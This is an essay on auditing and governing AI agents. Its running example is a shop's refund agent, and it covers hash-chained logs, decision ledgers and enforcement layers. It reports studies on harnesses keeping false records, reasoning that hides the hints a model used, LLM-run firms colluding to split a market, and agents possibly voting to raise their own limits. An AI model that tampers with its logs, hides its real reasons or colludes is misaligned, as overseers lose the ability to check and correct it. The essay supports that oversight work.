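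The agent's log also names no approval for another e-mail in the same case, but a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. The auditor therefore cannot tell whether there was a violation, and may treat a missing approval as one only if the record that should contain it is known to be complete. Losing the log is a separate fault, which Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting separately.

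### How a hash chain works

A log is useful only if nobody has changed it since it was written. *Auditable Agents* ranks protection against such changes on four levels. Level 0 is no protection. The log might be an ordinary database table in which anyone with access can change a recorded value from 300 to 200 without leaving a trace. At level 1, append-only, the software accepts new entries but refuses to delete or reorder old ones. If someone bypasses the software, nothing in the entries reveals the change. Level 2 is hash-chained records, and level 3 is signed records. At every level, an agent should be unable to edit its own log, because it could otherwise remove the evidence others use to check its conduct.

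A hash function turns any text into a short, fixed-length value, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for one such system:

$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{JCS}(e_i))$

$e_i$ is the entry, JCS is a standard way of writing the entry so that equal entries always give identical text, $\|$ joins the two pieces, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value $h_0$.

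SHA-256 is too laborious to work by hand, but a toy function shows the mechanism. Take the promise, the cap and the payment from the shop's log, and reduce each entry to its amount $a_i$. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + a_i) \bmod 997, \quad h_0 = 1$

| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash if the promise becomes 200 |
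|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 300 | 331 | 231 |
| Cap | 200 | 491 | 382 |
| Payment | 300 | 566 | 178 |

Suppose someone at the shop later wants to deny the promise and changes it to 200 euros. A checker recomputes the first hash, gets 231, and finds 331 in the log. If the culprit also replaces the stored hash with 231, the first entry passes, but the second entry's hash now comes out as 382, while the log has 491. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every hash to the end of the chain.

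With full access to the log, that is easy. The rewritten chain ends in 178 and is internally consistent. The only protection is that somebody else wrote down the old final value, 566, before the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, therefore provides a way for operators to copy the latest hash to outside storage that accepts only new entries. (The toy function has a weakness of its own, since a promise of 1,297 euros would have the same hash as one of 300. For SHA-256, nobody is known to have found two texts with the same hash.)

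A signature adds a secret key, whose holder signs an entry or a batch of entries. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed and that nothing has changed since. This makes it harder for an outsider to rewrite the log, but if the shop holds the key, it can rewrite its log and sign it again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if the operator runs an append-only log, auditors still have to trust the operator. A signature added in March can reveal later changes to the log, but not changes made between Tuesday and then.

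### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain can be intact even though an entry was false from the start. If the harness records that the manager approved when she did not, the chain will still verify. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a programming harness, and making the harness keep false records. The chain verified in all 14 runs where aider left out the model's reply and in all 14 where it added a sentence the model had never produced.

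Omissions can also be accidental. Dai and colleagues ran another harness, SWE-agent, as released. When the model requested several tool calls in a single reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records looked complete but left out rejected replies, mostly or partly for this reason.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, one language model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records and 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

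Comparing the harness's own log with a separate one kept outside the harness exposed all 28 false records. The separate log covered the traffic between harness and model, the programs started and the files changed, and simple rules checked each log against the other. In a stricter test, with the rules fixed before the runs, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

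An outside traffic log shows that the model received a message, but not whether the message was true. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so both records contained the same false result. A log of the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test failed. The shop's equivalent is the payment provider's own statement, which lists every refund regardless of what the agent's harness recorded.

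Entries can also disappear from the end of a chain. If someone deletes the payment from the toy example, the remaining two entries still verify, ending in 491. Shaw studied how an ordinary crash can cause this. His system decides whether an agent's tool call may run, and it responds only after writing the decision to permanent storage. He tested it with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes and network failures, in 70 runs with about 156,000 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the chain. He then changed a database setting so that the system responded before the write was secure. Crashes lost seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still verified.

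Writing the entry before acting can instead leave an entry for an action that never happened. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests were in the chain although the client never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An entry that permits a refund therefore doesn't prove that the agent paid it, so the shop has to record the permission and the result of the payment separately.

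All this makes it much easier to refute a claim about an agent than to support one. Take the claim that a manager approved every refund above 200 euros. If the log of approvals is complete, one authentic record of an unapproved refund above that amount refutes the claim. To support it, Zhao and colleagues show, the auditor needs evidence that no large refunds are missing from the log. A log written only by the audited party can't provide that evidence, because the party could leave out a refund and every entry it submitted would still verify. Legal duties to keep logs don't by themselves solve this, because they needn't specify who writes the record that would settle the claim.

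### Is good logging practical?

*Auditable Agents* offers three kinds of evidence, all based on tools its authors built. One kind, on how well current projects are prepared, comes from a program that scanned the source code of six well-known open-source agent projects without running it. The program reported 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

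The authors use these security flaws as a proxy. They argue that a project with such basic gaps is unlikely to meet the more demanding requirements of an audit, and call the result a lower bound. That is plausible, but a tool that fails to check its input may still log every call in full. The figure of 617 is also not a count of confirmed faults or of missing log fields. When the authors ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings. Automatic sorting classified 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its plug-ins. The six projects may have a different false-alarm rate.

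The evidence on delay is more direct. Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules, and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and less than about 23 milliseconds to 99% of them. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which component carried out each call more reliably than the chain of delegation that led to it.

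When many calls arrived at once rather than one after another, Shaw's system, running on a laptop, sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation and answered 99% of them within half a second. The chain is the bottleneck, because each entry needs the hash of the one before and this system secures each entry before starting the next. Few shops issue 58 refunds per second, but a company with thousands of busy agents might have to keep several chains or write entries in batches.

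When logs no longer exist, an auditor can sometimes still work out which agent wrote each part of a text, if the text was marked as the model wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives each agent a secret key, which shifts the probabilities of the tokens too slightly for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds the keys later scores how well each token fits each agent's key, averages the scores over a short stretch of text, and infers that another agent took over where the best-fitting key changes. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right one. In a harder test, on transcripts of failed tasks with all the agents' names removed, it identified the agent responsible for the failure in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

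With this method, the shop could determine whether its support agent or its billing agent wrote a disputed promise, though a one-line promise contains few tokens to average over. It could distinguish Monday's session from Tuesday's only if each had its own key. The agents must also be honest and have been marked in advance. The method identifies who wrote the text, not what the manager approved. If the approval doesn't appear in any entry or surviving text, later analysis can't recover it.

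The work does not yet include a complete audit of a deployed system. Its results suggest that recording approvals and protecting the records adds an acceptable overhead, which probably matters more to a team deciding what to build.

### Are the recorded reasons the real ones?

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Just before the payment, the shop's log might contain this reasoning: "The customer was promised 300 euros before the cap, so the exemption applies." This reads like the explanation a forum would ask for, but it may not describe what led to the payment.

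*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it gives a correct causal account of the computation that produced the output. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, adding a hint that points to a certain answer, and selecting the cases in which the model switches to that answer. A faithful explanation should then mention the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint. The models disclosed using a hint in well under 20% of cases, according to a summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) illustrates the worst case for a log, in which the hint changes the answer but barely changes the written reasoning. If the agent had paid because a sentence in its instructions told it to avoid complaints, its reasoning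 might still have cited only the exemption.

But written reasoning can also affect what an agent does. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small models move files, some of which were locked and off limits. They built pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and let each model reason about both. Neither model moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning about that history. When the researchers swapped in the reasoning from the unlocked version, one model moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104, even though the history still listed the file as locked.

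In another test from the same study, the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, and the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The models apparently followed the plan at the end of the reasoning, and the fact given as the reason for it had little effect by itself. The sentence about the exemption in the shop's log may also have had little effect on the decision, which would make the log harder for an auditor to interpret. The result may not apply to larger models, and in a variant where the lock changed along the way, swapping the reasoning had little effect on one of the two models.

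How faithful a model's written reasoning is probably depends on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A refund decision is easy for a current model, so its written reasons could have little to do with what it decides. Newer models may also need written reasoning for fewer tasks. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models and that the model could do far more without any. Some companies also don't provide the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI provides only summaries for GPT-5.5, so a shop that uses it can't log the original.

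An agent's stated intentions can't replace a record of its actions either. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to reason about whether they needed a tool before using one. Llama-3.3-70B often wrote that it would call the tool but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. A log of only its reasoning would have described calls that never took place.

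A better way to look for causes is to change the input and run the model again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated such experiments. In one case, a model had invented a file name for a tool call because it was instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. In another case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed some code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. A full investigation cost about one to two dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another model predict the effect of such changes better than it could from the transcript alone.

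The accountant could do the same with Tuesday's payment, provided the log contains the complete input, the model's version and its settings, and that version is still available. She would run the input thirty times as it was and thirty times without Monday's promise. If the agent pays 300 euros in nearly every run with the promise and hardly ever without it, the promise very likely caused the payment. This test measures how the model tends to respond to that input, so it can't establish with certainty what happened in Tuesday's run.

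Many audits don't require her to know what went on inside the model. Whether the refund was justified depends on the promise, the cap, the exemption and the approval, and she can check all of them in the log. The cause matters more when she wants to know whether the agent will do it again. If it paid to avoid a complaint, this customer got the right amount, but the next one who complains loudly enough may get 300 euros without having been promised anything. The log should therefore keep the model's reasoning in a separate field from the entries that establish what was promised, approved and paid, and label it as the model's statement.

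## Can a decision ledger bind an agent that does not remember the decision?

Because the approval is on record, the accountant can tell from the shop's log that Tuesday's refund was in order. In Wednesday's session, the agent has to decide about the next customer, and it needs the decision ledger to look up which decisions still apply.

### What an entry contains

Every new session comes to a decision as a stranger, so an entry has to contain everything a stranger would need to apply it. Suppose the shop's refund limit before Monday evening was 500 euros, in an entry called D0. Monday's two decisions could then look like this:

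| Field | Entry D1 | Entry D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refund 300 euros | Refund at most 200 euros |
| Authority | Support agent, within the limit in D0 | Manager |
| Scope | Order 4417 | All refunds by the support agent |
| Start | Monday 15:10 | Monday 18:30 |
| Expiry | On payment | None |
| Exceptions | None | Unpaid promises made before the start, once the manager approves the payment |
| Supersedes | Nothing | D0 |

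The authority field records who made the decision and what entitled them to make it. Monday's agent could promise 300 euros because D0 allowed up to 500, but it could not set that cap itself. The ledger software should fill in this field from the account that made the entry. If a model could write "the manager" there itself, a confused session could give itself permission.

D1 needs an expiry because the agent in Wednesday's session won't remember Tuesday's payment. If the promise still looked open, the shop might pay twice. D0 stays in the ledger, marked as superseded, so the accountant can see why a promise of 300 euros was allowed on Monday afternoon.

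To find the entries that apply to a case $x$ at time $t$, the software can compute

$A(x,t)=\{e : \text{start}_e \le t < \text{expiry}_e,\; x\in\text{scope}_e,\; x\notin\text{exceptions}_e,\; e \text{ not superseded at } t\}$

On Tuesday morning, Monday's customer falls within the scope of D1 and the exception to D2, and D2 has superseded D0. Only D1 applies to her, so she gets 300 euros once the manager approves. A customer who first asks on Tuesday is outside the scope of D1 and has no earlier promise, so only D2 applies and the limit is 200 euros. The case $x$ therefore has to include the date of the promise as well as the date of the request. A harness that supplied only Tuesday's date would offer both customers 200 euros, even though the ledger was correct.

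### When two entries disagree

Suppose Monday's agent also promised another customer 280 euros, which she hasn't claimed yet. On Wednesday the finance director adds the entry "no refund above 250 euros until the end of the month". The entry lists no exceptions, and its supersession field is empty. On Thursday the customer asks for her money.

Lawyers have three old rules of thumb for such conflicts, but here these lead to different amounts. Under the first two, a later rule overrides an earlier one and a higher authority overrides a lower one, so both point to 250 euros. Under the third, a specific rule overrides a general one, which points to 280. The director's entry also leaves it unclear what new customers should get. If it adds a second limit to the manager's cap, they can still get at most 200 euros, but if it replaces the cap, they can get 250.

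Giving each rule a priority number helps only if the numbers differ. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), agents in a simulation wrote their own rules, each with a priority. One rulebook had two top-priority rules that set minimum contributions, one counted over five turns and the other over ten, with different penalties for falling short.

It seems better to settle the conflict while the director, who knows the answer, is still submitting the entry. The software can find existing entries that overlap with the new one and ask the director whether it replaces them and whether it applies to open promises. If a conflict is still missed, Thursday's session should hold the payment and ask a person. The director also needs to be able to suspend the cap without replacing it, because if the new entry replaced D2 and then expired at the end of the month, the shop would have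 no refund limit.

### Reading a rule and being held to it

An agent can load the right ledger entry and still not follow it, as the tests of instruction files showed. A ledger that the agent only reads is therefore advice, whatever its entries are called. The ledger can bind the agent only if something outside the model also uses it.

Researchers worked on this problem well before language models, in systems where programs from different owners trade or cooperate. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum distinguish regimentation, which makes it impossible to violate a norm, from enforcement, which leaves violations possible and responds when somebody detects one, for example with a fine. The terms are a little confusing today, because an enforcement layer that refuses a payment before it goes out is regimentation in this older sense.

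Regimentation is appealing for an agent that forgets, because a blocked payment stays blocked whether or not the agent remembers the decision. Its main drawback is that a rule can be wrong for a particular case. *Governing Governance*, a 2017 dissertation, points out that regimentation leaves no room for exceptions, such as a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy.

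A fixed block at 200 euros would have this fault, but an enforcement layer that checks the ledger can let the exempt payment through. If nobody has recorded an exception for a case, such as a customer whose faulty dishwasher has flooded her kitchen, the layer needs a way to pass the request to a manager, who can add an entry.

Some actions are also hard to block. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. Software can check a payment because it goes through a tool, and the software should add up all payments for an order so that the agent can't split a large refund into small ones. But a promise in a chat doesn't go through a tool, so the agent may have promised a new customer 300 euros before the layer blocks the payment. The shop could require the agent to register each offer through a tool that checks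 the limit and creates the ledger entry, and treat amounts in the chat as binding only if they come with an entry number. However, a customer or a court may not accept that a written promise without a number doesn't count.

### A constitution that a model interprets

Nathan Schneider, who writes about how online communities govern themselves, has built a bot that takes a mostly advisory approach. *Govbot* (Schneider, 2026) describes how it runs votes and other procedures for groups on the social network Mastodon and the workplace chat service Slack. The group writes its rules in ordinary language, in a document called a constitution. A language model looks up the relevant passages and the current state of affairs, then decides what to do.

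*Govbot Architecture* (Schneider, 2026) describes records that resemble a decision ledger. The bot stores each procedure with its type, status, creator, deadline and the constitutional articles behind it, along with a list of events and a list of the bot's decisions. Each decision includes its reasoning, citations and calculations. The format has no separate fields for exceptions or for what a decision replaces. However, when a group publishes a new version of its constitution on Mastodon, the bot marks the old one as outdated and keeps it public.

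*Governance Architecture* (Schneider, 2026) follows one proposal through the system. A member, Alice, proposes that bans should require two moderators. The model finds that standard proposals stay open for six days and pass if more members agree than disagree, so it creates a record with a deadline and the expression `agree > disagree`. Six days later, a scheduled check finds that the deadline has passed. The software counts two votes for and one against, a calculator evaluates the expression, and the model records that the proposal has passed. The model doesn't need to remember Alice or her proposal.

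The calculator ensures correct arithmetic, but the model chooses what to calculate. The sample constitution in *Governance Constitution* (Schneider, 2026) allows any moderator to act immediately against spam or harassment. Alice's proposal would arguably amend that article. An amendment has to stay open for ten days and needs at least three times as many votes for as against, so at two votes to one it would have failed. The calculator would then have done the arithmetic correctly for the wrong rule, and the record would still have looked complete because it included reasoning and a citation.

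The safeguards against such mistakes mostly depend on people noticing them. Members can appeal against any action, a two-thirds vote can halt or reverse it, and the server's administrator keeps ultimate technical control. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, Schneider explains that he used to want strictly predictable software at the base of such systems, so that power would not shift to whoever runs the server. He changed his mind "quite reluctantly" because rigid systems proved hard to build, people found ways to exploit the letter of clear rules, and few members could understand complicated rules. An ordinary member can read and change a constitution written in plain language.

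That is an advantage, and a small community that can reverse a mistaken decision may accept the risk, but the shop can't easily recover a refund paid by mistake. Govbot was also at an early stage in February 2026 and needed further tests before deployment. Its documentation gives no figures on how often the model applies a constitution correctly.

### Fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a written rule achieves when breaking it is profitable. It uses a simulated market with two firms, each run by a language model, that sell the same two products. In every round, each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of each product falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Each model has to maximise its own firm's profit, and the two can't talk to each other.

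They can still collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to the competitor. The study builds on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the price of a product is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total quantity, and each firm makes one product for 40 dollars a unit and the other for 50. Each firm earns about 1,444 dollars per round if both compete, but can earn 1,800 if each sells only its cheaper product, making 60 units and charging 70 dollars. Customers then pay about 7 dollars more per unit.

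Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated collusion by how concentrated each product's market was and how far each firm specialised. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index,

$\text{HHI}=\sum_i s_i^2$

where $s_i$ is a firm's market share. With the figures above, the index is about 0.54 under competition and 1 when the firms split the market. That is an increase of 86%, and anything above 80% counts as severe collusion. The full scale runs from tier 0, no evidence of collusion, to tier 4, severe.

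One condition had no rules against collusion. In another, a notice in each firm's prompt prohibited coordinating quantities, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firms. The last condition added sanctions under a public rule graph, a machine-readable document that lists a firm's possible states (active, warned, fined, suspended), the permitted moves between them and the ways back to good standing.

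Each rule in the graph has an "or else" field, which the shop's ledger lacks. The rules follow a format from the study of institutions, which also has fields for who must do what and under what conditions. One rule requires a firm to choose its quantities independently, or else its status changes from active to warned. A program without a language model checked the public market data for signs of collusion. Another program applied the sanctions and could make only the status changes in the graph. It recorded each change in an append-only log, along with a hash that identified the exact version of the rules. Fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars.

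The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each condition had 90 runs.

| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Rule graph with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
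| Mean total profit, in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The rule graph reduced collusion in all six pairings, but the written prohibition made no reliable difference. The prohibition seemed to help when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, where the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but with GPT-5 Mini the tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The program that enforced the sanctions acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

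### Which part of the package worked?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result by incentives. If $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from collusion, $p$ the probability of a sanction and $S$ its expected cost, collusion no longer pays when

$pS \ge \Delta\pi$

By Lin's figures, collusion earns the firm 356 dollars more per round, and the lowest fine is 630 dollars (35% of 1,800). That fine alone would cancel the gain if the firm expected to be fined in at least 56% of rounds.

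But the firms in this condition received more than fines. In every round, their prompt included a notice with their own status, the other firm's status, what they had paid so far and how to recover. The advice was to "diversify across commodities", which lowers the scores for concentration and specialisation. Good conduct also earned credits that reduced later fines. The model may have responded to the money, to being told every round that it was under review, or to a clear instruction about what to do instead.

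To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed some runs with notices but no fines, and others with fines but no advice. While choosing their settings, they varied some parts, such as how prominent the fines were, but they don't report the results. The log is the least likely cause, because the firms never read it. It lets an auditor trace each fine to a rule and the supporting evidence, and the software generated the notices from the recorded state.

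The prohibition was also a rather weak example of a written rule. It didn't specify how much of each product a firm should make, and the same prompt included an instruction to maximise profit. A rule like "make at least 25 units of each product" might have worked better. So the experiment shows that this package worked and this prohibition didn't, but that isn't enough to support its conclusion that written prohibitions don't bind under such pressure.

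The firms did not have to remember anything, because each prompt supplied up to 30 rounds of market history, the firm's own notes and the running total of its fines. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a shop fines its agent on Monday and starts it in an empty session on Tuesday.

### A settlement where software checks every act

*Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) comes closer to addressing whether obligations outlast the agent's memory of them. In its simulated mining settlement, Copperhollow, five inhabitants have standing duties such as drawing water and hauling ore. Software checks each act an inhabitant attempts against the state of the simulated world. It refuses invalid acts and adds valid ones to an append-only ledger, and an act counts as having happened only if it is in the ledger.

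Before the experiments, the researchers named five properties that the ledger should preserve:

- There is a single accepted history.
- The software refuses every invalid act and gives a machine-readable reason.
- An inhabitant can recover its duties from the ledger alone.
- The software never accepts the same piece of work twice.
- It never accepts a false claim that a duty is complete.

They then tried to break these properties by interfering with the inhabitants' minds, which were ordinary programs with stores of beliefs. In one test, they removed the filter that determines which observations become lasting beliefs. The stores grew from about 800 beliefs to 44,000, and the number of accepted acts in a simulated week fell from about 17 to 6. The inhabitants became much worse at their work, but the ledger was still correct.

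In another test, the researchers killed the minds in the middle of a task and started fresh ones ten simulated minutes later. The software gave the new minds their duties from the ledger, and the first accepted act came another ten minutes later. In all three runs, no work was done twice. As in the shop on Tuesday morning, the new minds had no private memory but still took over the old ones' obligations.

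Marsden and colleagues also replaced all the minds with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that received only what the software sent it and kept nothing when it stopped. The five properties held in all 12 runs, including three in which the researchers killed and restarted the model. All 2,581 of the model's claims that a duty was complete were true, so the software never had a false claim to reject, as the researchers acknowledge.

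In a harder test of the ledger, the researchers told every inhabitant about a batch of ore that didn't exist. Inhabitants that trusted the source, or had no filter for such messages, tried to work with the ore about 900 times per run. Those that distrusted the source never tried. The software refused all 5,455 attempts. This kept the false claim out of the official history, but it didn't correct the misled inhabitants or stop them from wasting the week.

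An obvious objection is that Marsden and colleagues merely found properties they had built into the software. They reply that databases are also designed to keep their records consistent, and people still test whether they do so under load. That is a fair reply, but the tests provide better evidence for some properties than for others. The false ore and the restarts could have exposed faults in the refusals or in the recovery of duties, but there was no such test of the check on completion claims.

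A harder problem for the shop is that its enforcement layer can't check every claim a customer makes, whereas the settlement's software has a complete record of its world. That software can reject a false claim that someone has hauled ore because it records where the ore is. The shop's enforcement layer can check whether the shop has already paid for order 4417, but not whether the customer's dishwasher really leaks.

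### How keeping the old value prevented false accusations

In the other half of the study, the researchers kept the minds the same and changed how the settlement handled evidence. Saboteurs weakened the mine's supports at night, parts of it collapsed days later, and a tribunal, again an ordinary program, had to find the cause. The tribunal examined the site closely for tool marks only if the collapse came as a surprise. If a warning sign had been there for a long time, it looked less closely and sometimes blamed an innocent inhabitant.

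At first, a warning didn't include the reading it had replaced, so an alarm that had appeared overnight looked the same as an old one. The researchers repaired this by storing the previous reading with each new one. Over 107 verdicts on real sabotage, the repair had this effect:

| Verdict | Without the previous reading | With the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35 | 75 |
| Unexplained | 28 | 28 |
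| False accusation | 44 | 4 |

All of the improvement came from false accusations becoming correct verdicts. The tribunal left just as many cases unexplained, so it hadn't become more cautious. The stored reading serves the same purpose as the supersession field in the shop's ledger. The current entry correctly gives the refund limit as 200 euros, but only the entry it replaced shows that the limit was 500 euros when the agent made its promise.

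The benefit was uneven. The researchers ran the simulation from eleven starting points, and in several of them there were no false accusations to prevent. When they removed the previous readings again, in stages, the tribunal gave as many verdicts as before and left as many cases unexplained, but false accusations rose from 4 to 39 of 102. Someone who monitored only the number of resolved cases would not have noticed the increase. The shop has the same problem if it counts completed refunds without checking them against the promises.

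Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected worse evidence to make the tribunal less willing to reach a verdict before it made the verdicts wrong. When the previous readings went missing, the tribunal reached wrong verdicts without becoming more hesitant. The researchers also expected hesitation when they hid the inhabitants' beliefs, but the tribunal gave slightly more correct verdicts and made no false accusations. Nobody had seen the saboteurs, so those beliefs had mostly pointed to innocent people. When a later test added a truthful eyewitness, the beliefs became useful, as the researchers had predicted.

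They also expected their own minds to treat guesses with caution, but in each of three runs, one false guess led to more than 800 refused attempts because these minds did not learn from refusals. When another inhabitant had reserved something, the language model was refused it one to three times per run, compared with about 40 times for the original minds.

No capable agent tried to get round the rules in any of these experiments. The minds were confused, misinformed or new to the job, but none had a goal that rewarded finding a gap in the software, and the saboteurs followed a script. The evidence covers an agent that forgets or makes mistakes much better than one that looks for a way round the rules, such as splitting its refunds. The experiments also used only one simulated world, with three runs for most of the tests on minds, and outsiders can't yet rerun them because the software has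 not been released.

### Should agents write the rules themselves?

People designed the rules in both simulations. A company with many agents might prefer to let the agents propose ledger entries, or to have a program search for rules that work. Niranjani and colleagues compared these two approaches in a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Groups of six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, played three games. They gathered resources on a grid, traded goods with each other, or decided how much to pay into a common pool. In some runs they started without rules and voted every ten turns on proposals to add, modify or repeal one. In others they had to follow fixed rules that a search program had found beforehand, by repeatedly changing a rulebook and trying it out in the game. The researchers scored each run by

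$\text{score}=0.5P+0.3V-0.2C$

where $P$ is productivity, $V$ the share of agents that survived (an overseer regularly removed the weakest) and $C$ the amount of conflict. Because of the removals, the highest possible score was about 0.6.

| Game | No rules | Rules by vote | Rules by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Trading | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Common pool, payments multiplied by 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
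| Common pool, payments multiplied by 1 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Common pool, payments multiplied by 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The search did best on the grid and in the original version of the common pool. Neither method helped with trading, where a good offer depends on what the other side needs. In the common pool, each agent receives 10 tokens per round, and whatever the agents pay in is multiplied and shared equally. With a multiplier of 1.5, each agent ends up with 15 tokens if all of them pay in everything, though each would do better by keeping its own tokens. The search found a short rulebook under which agents pay in all 10 tokens, announce that they will, and spend a token to punish anyone who paid in less.

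The same rulebook became harmful when the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75. Full payment then turned 10 tokens into 7.5, but the agents kept paying because the rule required it. The agents that voted could see the new multiplier and did better. The rule made sense only while the multiplier stayed high, but as a ledger entry it had no expiry and no condition on its scope. The shop's cap could fail in the same way if the manager set it because of a cash shortage and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

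None of the 30 groups that voted adopted a rule under which an agent pays to punish another. Niranjani and colleagues attribute this to a reluctance to legislate against one's own members, but there are simpler explanations. The search program's instructions contained the scoring formula and a description of the punishment option, while the instructions for proposing rules contained neither. The search could also try many rulebooks, whereas agents in the common-pool game had only four rounds of voting, and the researchers had switched off the optional debate before each vote.

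Of the 30 groups, 29 adopted some kind of administrative penalty. In one rule, the agents wrote that the system would "automatically" adjust payments that were too low or too high. But every rule in the study was just text in a prompt, and no software existed to make the adjustments.

The rules from the search were also only text, but agents followed them closely enough to change the outcome. The threat of punishment may have helped, though the study records no tokens spent on punishment in any of the common-pool games. The specific instruction to contribute 10 tokens may have been enough. This fits the suspicion that the market's prohibition failed partly because it was vague, although the two studies used different models and games.

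This is a reason for the shop to write "refund at most 200 euros" rather than "be careful with large refunds", even if an enforcement layer checks every payment. Niranjani and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, combining the methods by using a search to produce the first rulebook and votes to amend it when conditions change. A shop that tried this would still need a manager to confirm each amendment, because otherwise the agents could vote to raise their own refund limit.

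## What should enter shared memory, and does it improve later work?

On Monday, a session of the shop's agent learned to check the refund limit before making an offer. The sessions on Tuesday and Wednesday still opened the ledger too late, and each had to withdraw an offer. Shared memory would pass Monday's lesson to every later session, along with any mistake in it.

### How one session's lesson reaches the others

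Suppose that at the end of Wednesday's session, the harness prompts the model for what later sessions should learn from it. The model proposes "Never offer more than 200 euros." The harness saves this as a candidate in a queue that working sessions don't read, and attaches the log entries for the offer, the blocked payment and the withdrawal as evidence. A search of the log adds Tuesday's session, in which the model made the same mistake, and Monday's, in which it checked first and had nothing to withdraw.

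The manager then reviews the candidate and finds that it draws the wrong lesson from accurate log entries. An agent that followed it would refuse to confirm 300 euros to the customer with the exempt promise, and would still offer 200 after the manager raised the cap. She rejects it and writes a new version: "Look up the current limit and its exceptions before naming an amount." The amount stays in the ledger, where she can change it. If she doubts the new version will help, she can rerun twenty old chats with and without it and count the withdrawn offers.

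When she accepts the lesson, the software records who proposed it, the evidence, who accepted it, which tasks it covers and which version it replaces. The rejected wording stays visible because another session will probably propose it again. The harness should load the lesson as soon as a customer mentions a refund, because an agent that reads it just before paying has already made the offer.

Existing systems often don't review memories between writing and using them. Ding and colleagues call this validation "the missing gate." Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents that use files to share what they have learned. Developers can export and manage these files, so they could add their own review.

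### Four ways to decide what stays

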